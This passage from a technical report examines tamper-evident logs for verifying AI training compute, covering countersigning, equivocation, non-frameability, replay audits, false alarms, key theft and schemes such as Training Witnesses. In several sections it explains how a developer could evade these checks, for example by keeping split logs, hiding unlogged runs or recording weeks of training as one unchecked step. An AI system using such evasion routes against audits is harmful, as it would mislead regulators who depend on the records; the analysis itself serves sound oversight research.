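With seven signatures, three dishonest countersigners can neither help the developer split the log nor block it by refusing to sign.

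The calculation assumes that honest countersigners keep records of what they signed. A countersigner that loses its records might unknowingly sign a second history, so it counts as dishonest in the calculation.

It also assumes that all readers use the same list of ten. The foreign government in the example might want to replace some of the countersigners with its own. If its list and the regulator's have eight names in common, two conflicting heads could share as few as two signers. If the lists have only six names in common, the heads might share none, and the developer could split the log even if every countersigner behaved honestly. The foreign government would be safer keeping the common list and requiring its own countersigner's signature in addition to the seven.

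### What non-equivocation gives a distributed system

The figures of ten countersigners and three traitors also fit a classic result about distributed systems. If f machines may behave arbitrarily, a group of n machines can agree on a value only if n > 3f, so ten machines can tolerate three faulty ones. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) attributes this limit to equivocation, the faulty machines' ability to send different messages to different recipients. If a global broadcast channel or another mechanism restricts that ability, n > 2f is enough, so seven machines can tolerate three faulty ones.

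Clement and colleagues showed that non-equivocation alone does not bring this saving when the network can delay messages for any length of time. The machines also need transferable authentication, which lets the recipient of a message prove to a third party who sent it. Digital signatures provide this. Clement and colleagues studied reliable broadcast, in which all honest machines must accept the same message, and must accept the sender's own message if the sender is honest. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) explains the result with three parties, who could be the developer, the regulator and an investor.

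Suppose first that the developer cannot equivocate, but nobody signs anything. The developer sends the true head to both readers, but the network delays the investor's copy. A dishonest regulator then tells the investor that the developer sent a different head. The investor cannot distinguish this from a case where the regulator is honest and the developer's message is late, so it accepts the false head. The regulator did not equivocate either, because it made only one claim about the head.

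Now suppose everyone signs, but the developer can equivocate. It sends one signed head to the regulator and a conflicting one to the investor, and the network delays messages between the two readers. Each reader must allow that the other may have crashed, so it accepts the head it received. The signatures will prove the fraud once the readers make contact, but by then each has accepted a different head.

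With both protections, n > 2f is sufficient. Clement and colleagues also show how to convert any protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates arbitrary misbehaviour, using the same number of machines and messages, although the messages become much longer. Decentralized Thoughts adds that non-equivocation alone might allow fewer machines to achieve something weaker than reliable broadcast, since the honest parties in the first case could at least have agreed with each other if the developer had waited for the investor's reply.

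The same reasoning could reduce the number of countersigners if each one kept its signing key in trusted hardware that prevents it from signing two conflicting heads. Any two heads with four signatures each out of seven must share a signer, and the hardware would stop that signer from signing both. Seven countersigners would then tolerate three dishonest or absent ones, provided that nobody broke the hardware.

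This result has two limits that matter for a training log. Reliable broadcast does not guarantee delivery if the sender is faulty, so a developer can still stop sending heads. The conversion checks that each machine's messages follow correctly from its inputs, but it treats inputs from outside the system, such as the operation count in a training log, as valid.

### Countersigning networks in 2025 and 2026

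Logs are easy to build. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add one to a service for looking up encryption keys. Reliable countersigners are harder to find. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, on the developers' site transparency.dev, describes an effort to start a global network of them with a dedicated device called the ArmoredWitness.

The countersigners that several organisations offered in the first half of 2026 were mostly for testing. In April, Google ran one for development, which it might reset at any time without notice, and one for staging, the final test before regular service. It was still preparing a production version. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says its monitoring does not page anyone. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging countersigner,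 and promises to support the testing one until December 2029. These would be adequate for a pilot, but a regulator that wanted seven signatures out of ten from independent production services could not have obtained them from these three organisations.

The web's certificate system may soon increase the supply of parties that countersign logs. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would have each certificate authority log everything it issues. Other parties would check the log and countersign it, and each certificate would include their signatures. The next version, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), was still a work in progress in May.

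Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome will rely on these certificates for protection against quantum computers, and that Google planned to take applications for test countersigners from July 2026. In a later phase, SecurityBrief reports, Google plans to invite companies that already run Certificate Transparency logs to help launch the public system. Countersigning would then become a routine part of the web, and the same companies could add a few training logs with negligible extra load, at one head a day.

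The format of the evidence is also being standardized. RFC 9942, which became final on 30 June 2026, defines portable receipts that can carry inclusion and consistency proofs (IETF, 2026). A regulator could check such a receipt without using the developer's software.

Some AI services already have public logs of their server software. Apple announced in 2024 that it would log every production software build for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. It also said the phones would send data only to servers running a logged build. This protects users against secret changes to the software that processes their requests, but it does not cover how Apple trained the models.

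### Comparing a secret log

A developer that doesn't want to publish its log's contents can still let readers compare the log by publishing only the heads and showing each reader the entries that reader is entitled to see. Countersigners need only hashes, so the developer doesn't have to show them any entries.

However, the hashes can reveal the entries' contents if they are as easy to guess as a chip count. The inclusion proof for entry 3 in the first section contained h4, the hash of entry 4. If each entry held only a date and an operation count to three significant figures, there would be 900 possible counts for a given power of ten, and a laptop could hash them all and compare the results with h4 in less than a second. Countersigners could do the same every day, because a consistency proof for one new entry includes that entry's hash.

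As with a commitment, the developer can guard against this guessing by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry. With a 256-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 10^77 salts for each possible count. The developer should choose a new salt for each entry, because a reader who learned a reused salt from one entry could use it to guess the contents of others.

The salt must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the developer could equivocate within a single entry by moving the boundary between the figure and the salt. It could open the string 15600417 to one reader as the figure 156 followed by the salt 00417, and to another as the figure 1560 followed by the salt 0417.

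Secrecy also lets the developer put two entries for day 58 into the same log, one low and one high, and show each reader whichever one is convenient. Both inclusion proofs would be valid, and both readers would hold the same head. Readers who see only selected entries would miss the conflict, which would be obvious to anyone who saw the whole log.

Fixed positions solve this. If the rules put day 58 in position 58, the inclusion proof is enough, because checking it involves the entry's position as well as its content. CONIKS, a log of users' encryption keys that Dowling and colleagues compare with Certificate Transparency, similarly uses a user's identity to determine where the entry goes in the tree. The drawback is that CONIKS has no short consistency proof for the whole log, and a checker has to verify each key separately in each new version.

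### Ways around a single history

All these methods detect conflicting heads for a single log. A developer can evade them by keeping two logs of the same run under different companies. The subsidiary that carries out the run signs the regulator's log, and the parent signs the investors' log. Neither company has used its key to sign conflicting heads, and honest countersigners will treat the logs as unrelated and sign both.

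The regulator could require the developer to register one log for each run and to name that log in its documents for investors. The fingerprint of the final weights would provide a further check. If both logs end with the same fingerprint but different operation counts, at least one of the counts is false. If the fingerprints differ, the developer can claim that there were two runs, and the regulator must find out whether the logs cover every run.

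The developer can also keep a single log but explain it differently to different readers. It might tell investors that an entry of 1.56×10^26 counts the operations used in training. It might tell the regulator that the same figure is the most the chips could have performed, and that only 58 percent of it, or about 9×10^25, went into training. Both readers have the same entry and the same head. To prevent this, the log should include the definition of each field and the method of measurement, so that the explanation is as hard to change as the number. Any later explanation should also go into the log.

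A more ordinary problem is that some readers never compare heads. If a developer shows one version of the log to twenty investors and another to the regulator, the investors can compare heads with each other every day and find nothing. Only a comparison with the regulator would reveal the split, and an investor who discovers that the company has understated its compute to the regulator may keep quiet, since exposing it would hurt the investment. Dowling and colleagues leave this silence out of their model because cryptography cannot force anyone to report what they find. They suggest that legal agreements would deal with it better.

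Countersigning helps because it does not depend on the investors' goodwill. A rule requiring the regulator to publish each head the day it arrives would also help. If the entries are salted, a head reveals little more than the length of the log, so the developer would have no good reason to object. An employee who had seen the investors' version could then expose the second log by publishing one of its signed heads.

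## Non-frameability, or protecting an honest developer from false proof

Two conflicting log heads are evidence against the example developer only if nobody else could have made them. If a rival could forge the developer's signature, or a regulator could build a convincing false case from an honest log, the developer would have good reason to log as little as possible. The readers need this protection too, because without it a guilty developer could dismiss a true accusation by saying that an enemy might have fabricated the evidence.

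### Three definitions

Li and colleagues define non-frameability with another game, in which an adversary tries to act in an honest user's name. The adversary may have the user sign as many transactions as it likes. It wins if it produces a different transaction, Tx*, that passes for the user's own and moves the contract to a valid state. In the example, a rival who collected all 90 of the developer's signed entries would still have to forge a 91st to win.

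Their theorem limits the adversary's chance to a sum of three terms:

Pr[adversary wins] ≤ Pr[forging a signature] + Pr[breaking persistence] + negl(λ).

The proof removes the adversary's advantages one at a time. First, the adversary receives invalid transactions in place of genuine signed ones, which makes a difference only if it can forge a signature. Next, the contract stops running and returns a random state, which makes a difference only if the ledger would have accepted an invalid transaction, and that would break persistence. The adversary can then win only by luck, which accounts for the last term.

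The bound is only as good as its largest term, which on a ledger with few operators is probably persistence. Corrupt operators still cannot produce the developer's signature, so a judge who checks the signature on the entry, instead of relying only on the contract's state, has to worry only about forgery.

Dowling and colleagues consider a different false accusation, that a log left something out. Certificate Transparency logs accept an entry before they publish it, and the operator signs a promise to include it within a fixed maximum delay. Suppose the example developer accepts an incident record from its cloud provider at noon on day 40 and promises to log it within 24 hours. To show that the developer broke this promise, an accuser needs:

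1. the promise, with the developer's valid signature;
2. a validly signed log head dated at least 24 hours after the promise;
3. a list of entries that matches the head and lacks the promised one.

Dowling and colleagues call their property promise-incl. They prove that nobody can assemble these items against an honest log without forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The accuser may request any promises, heads and proofs, and decides when the clock advances. But the honest log in the experiment automatically adds every promised entry by the deadline. If a power cut makes a real log miss the deadline and then sign a head without the entry, all three items are genuine, and Dowling and colleagues treat them as evidence of misbehaviour.

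In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a more general definition for parties that others must partly trust, such as notaries. A procedure called the judge examines the evidence and decides whom to blame, if anyone. The judge must blame somebody whenever the protocol misses its goal, and must never blame an honest party. The second requirement, called fairness, is the counterpart of non-frameability. Kuesters and colleagues applied their definitions to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, found that one of the protocols was unusable in practice, and proposed a fix.

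A verdict can be fair without identifying a single culprit. *AUC*, by Graf, Küsters and Rausch, expresses verdicts as logical formulas, so dis(developer) ∨ dis(provider) means that at least one of the two was dishonest. A regulator who finds a false chip count for rented machines may be able to conclude only that, and would risk framing an honest company by naming just one.

They also distinguish judges by the evidence each one uses. Anyone can repeat the work of a judge who uses only public data. A mandated judge, such as an outside auditor, works from evidence that the participants hand over. If the entries were sealed, the regulator in the example would be a mandated judge, and the developer could show others that a verdict was mistaken only by opening the entries to them.

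| Definition | What an accuser should be unable to produce | What the protection assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' game | A new transaction in an honest user's name | Unforgeable signatures and a robust ledger |
| Dowling and colleagues' promise-incl | Proof that an honest log broke a promise it kept | Unforgeable signatures, a sound hash function and a log that meets its deadlines |
| Kuesters and colleagues' fairness | A verdict against an honest party | Depends on the protocol and the judge |

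The first two properties rule out forged evidence but not the misreading of genuine evidence. Fairness is broader, since a judge who misreads a record and blames an honest party violates it. But each protocol needs its own proof of fairness, and the proofs use a strict definition of honesty. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes) defines a party as honest if it follows the prescribed behaviour and dishonest if it may deviate, and a developer whose disk failed doesn't fit either definition very well.

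### A flipped bit in 2021

On 30 June 2021, the monitoring service Cert Spotter raised an alert about DigiCert's Certificate Transparency log Yeti 2022. The service had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries, and their root did not match the one in the signed head. Ayer (2021) explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that such a mismatch means the log's contents have changed, perhaps to conceal a malicious certificate.

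Ayer, who runs Cert Spotter, traced the problem to entry 65,562,066 and tried flipping each bit of its correct hash in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

The one-bit difference is good evidence against a swapped certificate. The hash of a substitute would differ from the original in about 128 of its 256 bits. Only 256 possible hashes differ from the original in exactly one bit, so the chance that a given substitute would produce one of them is 256/2^256, or 2^−248. A one-bit difference does not rule out sabotage, because an operator could flip a bit on purpose to make an embarrassing entry impossible to check. Readers can defend against this by keeping their own signed copies of entries.

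DigiCert could not repair the log. Andrew Ayer told the mailing list that a repair would require finding data that produced the flipped hash, which nobody knows how to do. The log's promise for that entry had also become impossible to check. An accuser could hold the promise and a later head, but not the third item that Dowling and colleagues require, because no known list of entries matches the damaged root. DigiCert could not produce the inclusion proof that would have cleared it either, so people had to decide whether it was at fault without cryptographic proof.

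O'Brien (2021) wrote in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault. Chrome retired the log from 21 July, but the log's promises from before that date still counted towards a certificate's requirements if the certificate also had a promise from a log Chrome had not retired. Chrome and Apple had planned for such failures by requiring promises from several logs. According to Ayer, seven logs had already failed without affecting web users.

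An independent copy can sometimes make a corrupted log recoverable. The staff timeline in *Oak 2022* (2022), an incident report on a log that Let's Encrypt operated, describes a scan that found 3,483 suspicious entries. Comparing these with Google's mirror of the log showed that 370 were corrupted, and the mirror still had the correct data for all of them. A developer that wrote its training entries to two separately run logs would have similar protection, and the second copy would help it show that a mismatch in the first was an accident.

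### A gap after a crash

Large training runs stop and restart. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 chips. The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training and the rest, nearly 6 percent of the total, was lost to failures and other engineering problems. At that rate the example developer would lose about five of its 90 days, though a cluster of 50,000 chips has many more parts that can fail.

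If the developer logs nothing on day 61, the ledger will show that no entry arrived, and the contract will correctly mark the day as missed. A suspicious regulator could infer that the chips spent the day on a secret job of 1.73×10^24 operations. The developer can log the failure, the restart and the saved state from which training resumed, but an entry about idle chips is no easier to verify than one about busy chips.

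The restart causes a subtler problem, because the log can end up with two histories of the same steps. Suppose the developer saves the full training state at step 5,000 and the cluster crashes at step 5,060. The developer has to rerun 60 steps, and if it logs a fingerprint of the weights after each one, ordinary training will probably produce different fingerprints the second time. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of the data and of every sum, so a restarted run repeats its earlier steps exactly, even on a different number of machines. Matching fingerprints would then support the developer's account of where it resumed, but not its account of what the chips did while training was down.

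A crash can also create false proof of equivocation. Suppose the log server signs and sends the head for day 58, then fails before saving the entry. It restarts from the previous night's backup, writes a new entry for day 58 with a slightly different timestamp, and signs again. There are now two valid heads for 58 entries, with different roots. The developer signed both, so Li and colleagues' theorem does not protect it, and a contract that automatically confiscates deposits would take the developer's. To prevent this, the server should save each entry before signing and, after any restart, ask the countersigners for the last head they saw.

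Overdue promises are easier to handle. An accuser needs a head dated after the deadline that lacks the promised entry. If the developer adds all overdue entries before signing anything else, no such head exists, although the entries are still late. This works only if the list of promises survived the crash. Some database failures are unrecoverable. DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, announced the retirement of several logs after such failures. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, did the same for another log with unrecoverable errors.

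### Honest runs that fail a replay check

In a replay check, an auditor reruns selected training steps from a saved state to see whether they give the recorded result. An honest run can fail because of the rounding differences that the first section described. Many models train in a number format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. Hence

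(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

More precise formats have the same problem in later digits. Donaghy and colleagues list several causes besides the order of addition. Some chips multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different chips also draw different random numbers from the same seed.

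A regulator who replayed steps on the wrong type of chip and demanded identical results could therefore fail an honest developer on almost every check. That many failures would make the mistake obvious, but a rare false alarm is more dangerous because it looks like real evidence of cheating.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the regulator makes 10,000 independent checks of an honest run. The chance of at least one false alarm is

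1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A single failed check is thus about what the regulator should expect from an honest developer. The full distribution shows how many failures would be suspicious:

| False alarms in 10,000 checks | Chance for an honest run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% |

If the regulator accuses the developer only after five failures, it will wrongly accuse an honest one about once in 270 cases, but a developer who tampered with only a few steps will usually escape accusation. If the regulator instead treated every failure as proof, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million to keep the overall risk of a wrongful accusation at 1 percent.

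Repeating a failed check on other equipment protects an honest developer better than setting a high threshold. If the second check were independent, both would fail by accident only once in 100 million cases. Repeating it on the same equipment may not help, because a rounding difference can recur exactly. Shared causes also make false alarms cluster. If false alarms always came in groups of 100, an honest developer would have about a 1 percent chance of any alarm, but it would then face 100 failures and look guilty.

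### Exact replay and tolerances

Recent work offers two ways to reduce these alarms. One makes the computation exactly repeatable, and the other accepts small differences.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) chose exact repetition on matching chips and software. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and replayed 2,100 steps, all of which matched to the last bit. Repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping added 13 to 50 percent to the 7-billion-parameter model's training time, depending on the length of the text sequences. If the same held for the example developer, its 90-day run would take 102 to 135 days.

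They also report no false alarms in 15,000 simulated honest cases. Even if these had been real checks, that result would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1 in 5,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 checks would have an 86 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Exact arithmetic is a better reason for confidence, because it removes the known cause of the alarms.

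Xia and colleagues' procedure can still fail an honest developer for keeping incomplete records. A saved state has to include the weights, the optimizer's internal values, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, or the replay may diverge from the original run. If the developer cannot produce a required file, the auditor rejects the run, just as it would if the developer had destroyed the file to hide something. However, the procedure uses unusual loss values only to decide where to look, not to reject a run. This is a useful safeguard because honest runs have unusual loss values too.

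Donaghy and colleagues went further and made every step of their run repeatable on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. An auditor can then use whatever machine is available, which matters to a foreign government that cannot buy the developer's chips. But their run was about five times slower than a well-optimized ordinary one. At that speed, the example developer would need 450 days, or 250,000 chips, which no company is likely to accept.

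*Hawkeye* (2026) puts the burden on the auditor instead. It reproduces the exact rounding of NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, without changing the software that ran on the original chip. The auditor must know which type of chip that was. If the developer recorded the wrong type for part of a mixed cluster, honest steps could fail the audit, so the log should give the chip type for every step.

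*TAO* (2025) takes the tolerant approach. It sets limits on the acceptable error for each kind of operation, partly from theory and partly from measurements of honest errors, and it narrows a dispute down to a single operation. Developers can keep their normal software and speed. But a limit based on measurements produces false alarms. If the auditor sets it at the 99.99th percentile of honest errors, one honest result in 10,000 will exceed it, the same rate as in the example above.

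Tolerances can also help a dishonest developer cheat. Xia and colleagues argue that an adversary could accumulate small shifts that each stay within the limit, and *Hawkeye* warns that a provider could hide harmful changes in the rounding. Loosening the limit to protect honest developers therefore protects dishonest ones too. Exact replay avoids this trade-off, and given the low overhead that Xia and colleagues measured, it seems the better choice where auditors can obtain matching chips.

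Exact replay has one remaining source of false alarms. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during training, a healthy chip will not reproduce the result. Later steps may still replay correctly from the damaged state, leaving one bad step among thousands of good ones. Tampering with a single step would leave the same pattern. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) studies catching such flips with a checksum on each matrix multiplication. Its tests of the false-alarm rate include 20,000 fault-free multiplications on a single Tesla T4. In a separate test, all 44 operations gave identical results when repeated on that machine, but according to the paper, the same should not be assumed of other hardware. A developer that ran such checksums during training and logged the alarms could point to an alarm recorded before the accusation.

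Liu describes a method that combines quick fingerprints with occasional replay challenges, tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters. More challenges raise the chance of rejecting a bad run, but also of rejecting a good one unless the false-alarm rate is practically zero, so any such scheme should publish both rates.

### The stolen key

Suppose an entry in the developer's name appears on day 70, admitting that the model failed a safety test and that the company hid the failure. The developer says a thief stole its key. If the regulator accepts this excuse without evidence, the developer can disown any inconvenient entry, and the log no longer provides non-repudiation. But if the regulator never accepts it, anyone who steals the key can frame the developer.

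The formal definitions do not resolve this conflict. A signature scheme counts as unforgeable only against someone who lacks the private key. Künnemann and colleagues give the example of a hospital where doctors sign exceptional requests for patient records. If an adversary obtains two doctors' keys and signs requests for them, both doctors count as dishonest, and blaming them counts as correct. This simplifies protocol analysis, but the doctors could reasonably say they had been framed.

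DigiCert (2020) announced on 3 May 2020 that the signing key of its CT2 log might have leaked through a flaw in server-management software. It did not believe that anyone had misused the key, but as a precaution it told certificate authorities to replace any promises the log had signed after 5 p.m. Mountain time on 2 May. Ayer notes that browsers later retired the log but did not distrust it completely, even though anyone who had stolen the key could have forged promises.

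A dated cut-off of this kind is a sensible compromise, but someone has to choose the date. There are several possible rules:

| Which entries become invalid | Weakness |
|---|---|
| All those after the theft, on a date the owner states | The owner can choose a date that removes an awkward entry |
| Only those after the owner's report reaches the ledger | A thief can frame the owner until then |
| Those the owner disputes within 72 hours of publication | The owner has to watch the log constantly |

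The third rule suits a training log best. The log has only one entry a day, so watching it takes little effort, and the developer cannot wait until a regulator asks about an entry three months later to claim that its key was stolen. The regulator should also disregard any signed statement that never appeared in the log, since a thief could show one privately and the developer would have no chance to dispute it. An append-only log also prevents someone who steals the key on day 70 from inserting an entry among those for day 20.

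The developer can make theft of its signing key less likely by keeping it in a hardware device that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder might still get the device to sign something. If the device counts its signatures and the count is 91 when the developer has records of only 90, the developer has some evidence for its claim that an intruder made the extra one.

Requiring several signers helps against both theft and false denial. Suppose three people hold keys, any two must sign, and each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is about 0.03 percent. To disown an entry, the developer would also have to claim two thefts, which is much harder to believe than one. But it is doubtful that the thefts would be independent. Böck (2020), in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log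 compromised*, reports that attackers widely exploited the software flaw behind that compromise, and one such flaw could expose all three keys if they were on similar servers. DigiCert said its three other logs were unaffected. At least one of the developer's signers should therefore use separate systems, and preferably work for another organisation.

### An accusation without a shared log

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub in which it accused Huawei of adapting its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba, instead of training it from scratch. As evidence, the group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer statistics of the two models' attention weights. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had based Pangu on further training of another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the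 open-source code it used.

The accusation rested on HonestAGI's own test, applied to published weights, so it could be wrong even if nobody had forged anything. A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence if unrelated models rarely score above 0.5, but very weak evidence if models with similar designs often score above 0.9. As with a replay check, readers need the false-alarm rate on a large set of models whose origins are known. Huawei's denial was no easier to check, because outsiders had no training record that both sides accepted.

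A log made during training could have settled much of the dispute. Its first entry would contain a commitment to the starting weights and to the random seed that produced them. Huawei could open the commitment, and an auditor could then regenerate the weights from the seed. The auditor could also replay some early steps and check that the last fingerprint in the log matched the published model. Comparing hashes with Qwen's would not be enough, because a developer could rearrange copied weights.

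The auditor would also need to check later steps in the run, where a developer could swap in weights from elsewhere. Even a clean result would not show whether Huawei had trained on Qwen's outputs, unless the log also included a commitment to the training data. The log would have to predate the accusation, because people who already doubted Huawei would not believe a record it produced afterwards.

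## Whether the logged compute is true and complete

A log could have all three properties and still contain the example developer's false total of 9×10^25 operations. The developer could also log its 90-day run accurately but leave out another run on rented chips.

An auditor can test whether a log entry is true by comparing it with traces of the work it describes, but a missing run has no entry to compare. To check that the log is complete, the auditor needs evidence about the chips themselves. Replaying every logged step would not reveal an unlogged run on rented chips.

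With some proposed ledgers, the auditor doesn't test whether the logged compute is true or complete. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), each entry holds a step number, the IDs of the documents used, test scores and a commitment to the new weights. The auditor recomputes the root of the document IDs, follows the hash chain to its end, compares the first and last weights with the ones the developer named, and checks that the scores agree with the entries. The auditor doesn't rerun any of the training, so a developer could invent everything between the first and last weights and still pass.

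The signed claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* have a similar limit. Each claim includes the fingerprint of the file it describes, which stops anyone from attaching the claim to a different model. But the chip type and the start and end times are whatever the developer entered.

### What the count includes

Before anyone can check a total, the developer and its readers have to agree on what it includes. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token, a word or part of a word in the training text. Two of the six go into the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and four into the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. The example developer's total would fit a model with a trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens of text:

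6 × 10^12 × 2.6×10^13 = 1.56×10^26.

These are useful operations. A regulator could instead multiply the running time by the chips' peak speed, which Shavit puts at 10^15 operations per second for an NVIDIA H100. If the example developer's chips have the same peak, its run passes California's threshold on day 24 instead of day 58. Some training software saves memory by repeating the forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter and token. Adding these to the useful operations gives a figure between the other two.

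| Counting rule | Total for the same run |
|---|---|
| Useful operations | 1.56×10^26 |
| Useful operations and repeated forward passes | 2.08×10^26 |
| Peak operations | 3.89×10^26 |

The peak figure is the easiest to check, since an inspector needs only the number of chips and how long they ran. However, it overstates the computation done when chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The rule of thumb also has to be applied carefully to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites Kimi K2, which has roughly a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion for each token. Counting all of them would overstate the useful operations by a factor of about 31.

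The log should record abandoned work in a separate field, so that each reader can choose whether to count it. Suppose training goes wrong on day 30 and the developer returns to the weights it saved on day 20. The ten lost days took 1.73×10^25 operations, none of which affected the final weights. Leaving them out makes sense if a threshold is meant to identify capable models, but a developer could then exclude a secret run by calling it a failure.

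In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training favours the better ones. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and updating the weights takes six. If the developer generates eight tokens for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, and a count of the updates alone would miss 73 percent of the work. California and New York both count reinforcement learning, so whether generation is counted could decide whether a model falls under their laws.

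Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can also take a lot of compute to produce. A model with a trillion parameters performs 10^25 operations to write 5 trillion tokens, which equals the European threshold before the new model has begun training. If three new models learn from the same text, the parties need a rule for whether to count the full amount toward each one. Separate fields for these categories would let readers add up the ones their law requires.

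### From proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Once the rules are settled, an auditor can test the record by replaying parts of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early version of this, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer regularly saves the weights and a list of the data used since the last save, and a verifier reruns the training between some of the saves. Liu considers this impractical for large models because it requires saving so much weight data so often.

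Proof-of-learning also assumes that a false record will not lead to the same weights. Shavit thought it plausible that a second valid record would be very hard to find, but two different data records can produce the same weights. For example, a model with a single weight w might predict y as wx and train on the squared error. The gradient, which determines the update, is 2x(wx − y). If w starts at 0, the example x = 1, y = 4 gives a gradient of −8, and so does x = 2, y = 2, so both produce the same new weight.

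Forgery is much harder with a large model because billions of numbers have to match at once, though a replay check that tolerates small differences makes it easier. Such a match matters most for claims about data, because a forger who wants to understate compute needs a second record with fewer steps, not just different examples. In both cases, committing to the data and the procedure before training starts leaves the forger much less freedom.

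Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took a statistical approach to proof of training data in 2023. Language models are briefly better at predicting text they have just been trained on, so a verifier can test saved weights for signs of the data listed in the record. The test takes little compute, but Liu found that it could not reliably detect undeclared data added to the declared data.

Liu's *Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, records every update and replays a few at random. The first record commits to the starting weights and to the training function, the code that turns one state of the model into the next. A checking program on the developer's machines then does the following at each step:

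1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's internal values and a hash of the data for this step.
2. The developer trains on the data, and the program records the new weights and optimizer values in the same way.
3. The program hashes these records together with the earlier chain and a random number issued for this run, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.01 or less, it checks the step.
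4. To check a step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training function again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the one before.

The choice in step 3 depends on the records from steps 1 and 2, so a developer who reports a false result must commit to it before learning whether the program will check it.

Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the product. If the narrow matrix has 100 columns, a change to a row of weights must alter at least 101 of them to leave the product the same and go undetected.

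Liu tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, the method made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1 percent of updates checked, the program detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. In another test, an attacker altered a finished model to change its behaviour on chosen text while trying to preserve the fingerprint. The fingerprint still revealed every attempt plotted in the paper.

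At the same overhead, the example developer's run would take 107 days instead of 90, which is a lot to ask but not absurd. The larger uncertainty is whether the overhead would stay the same at scale, because the performance tests used one or two chips and the example developer has 50,000.

### What random checks can catch

Suppose a developer falsifies 300 steps, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being checked. The chance that the program checks at least one of them is

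1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95.

The same calculation applies to an auditor who picks 300 steps at random from a run in which 1 percent are false, or to an inspector who picks 300 chips at random from a fleet in which 1 percent took part in a secret run. The size of the run or fleet hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

The 95 percent figure assumes that checking a false step always exposes it, but Liu's proof guarantees less. If a change is invisible to the fingerprint and leaves the optimizer's values alone, only the check of one randomly chosen weight can catch it. When 101 of 2 billion weights are wrong, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 5 in 10 billion per false step, rather than the assumed 1 in 100. The tests suggest that useful cheating of this kind is difficult, but the 95 percent figure holds only for changes that the fingerprint or the optimizer check detects.

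Random checks are also likely to miss a single large false entry. The example developer could train normally for 52 days and log all of it, train for another 38 days without logging, and then record the result as a single step. The program would have a 99 percent chance of skipping that step. An auditor should also check the steps where the loss fell abruptly or the clock jumped. If the developer has to post a log head every day, a gap of 38 days would be hard to explain.

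The checking program is another weak point, because it runs on machines the developer controls. The fast version of Liu's system hides the program's logic and keys in obfuscated code, and assumes the developer cannot forge, extract or modify it. This assumption seems good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the system's intended uses. It is harder to justify for a company that has billions of dollars at stake and can study the program for as long as it likes.

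Liu also describes a version that replaces the obfuscated code with a cryptographic proof. A simpler alternative is to have outsiders do the replaying. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee rerun random intervals and pays the trainer only if all of them pass. The outsiders then need access to the weights and data, and have to handle false alarms from rounding differences.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

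A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that certain weights came from training on certain data without showing either to the regulator. This would especially suit the foreign government, which could check the proof without trusting the developer or the developer's home regulator.

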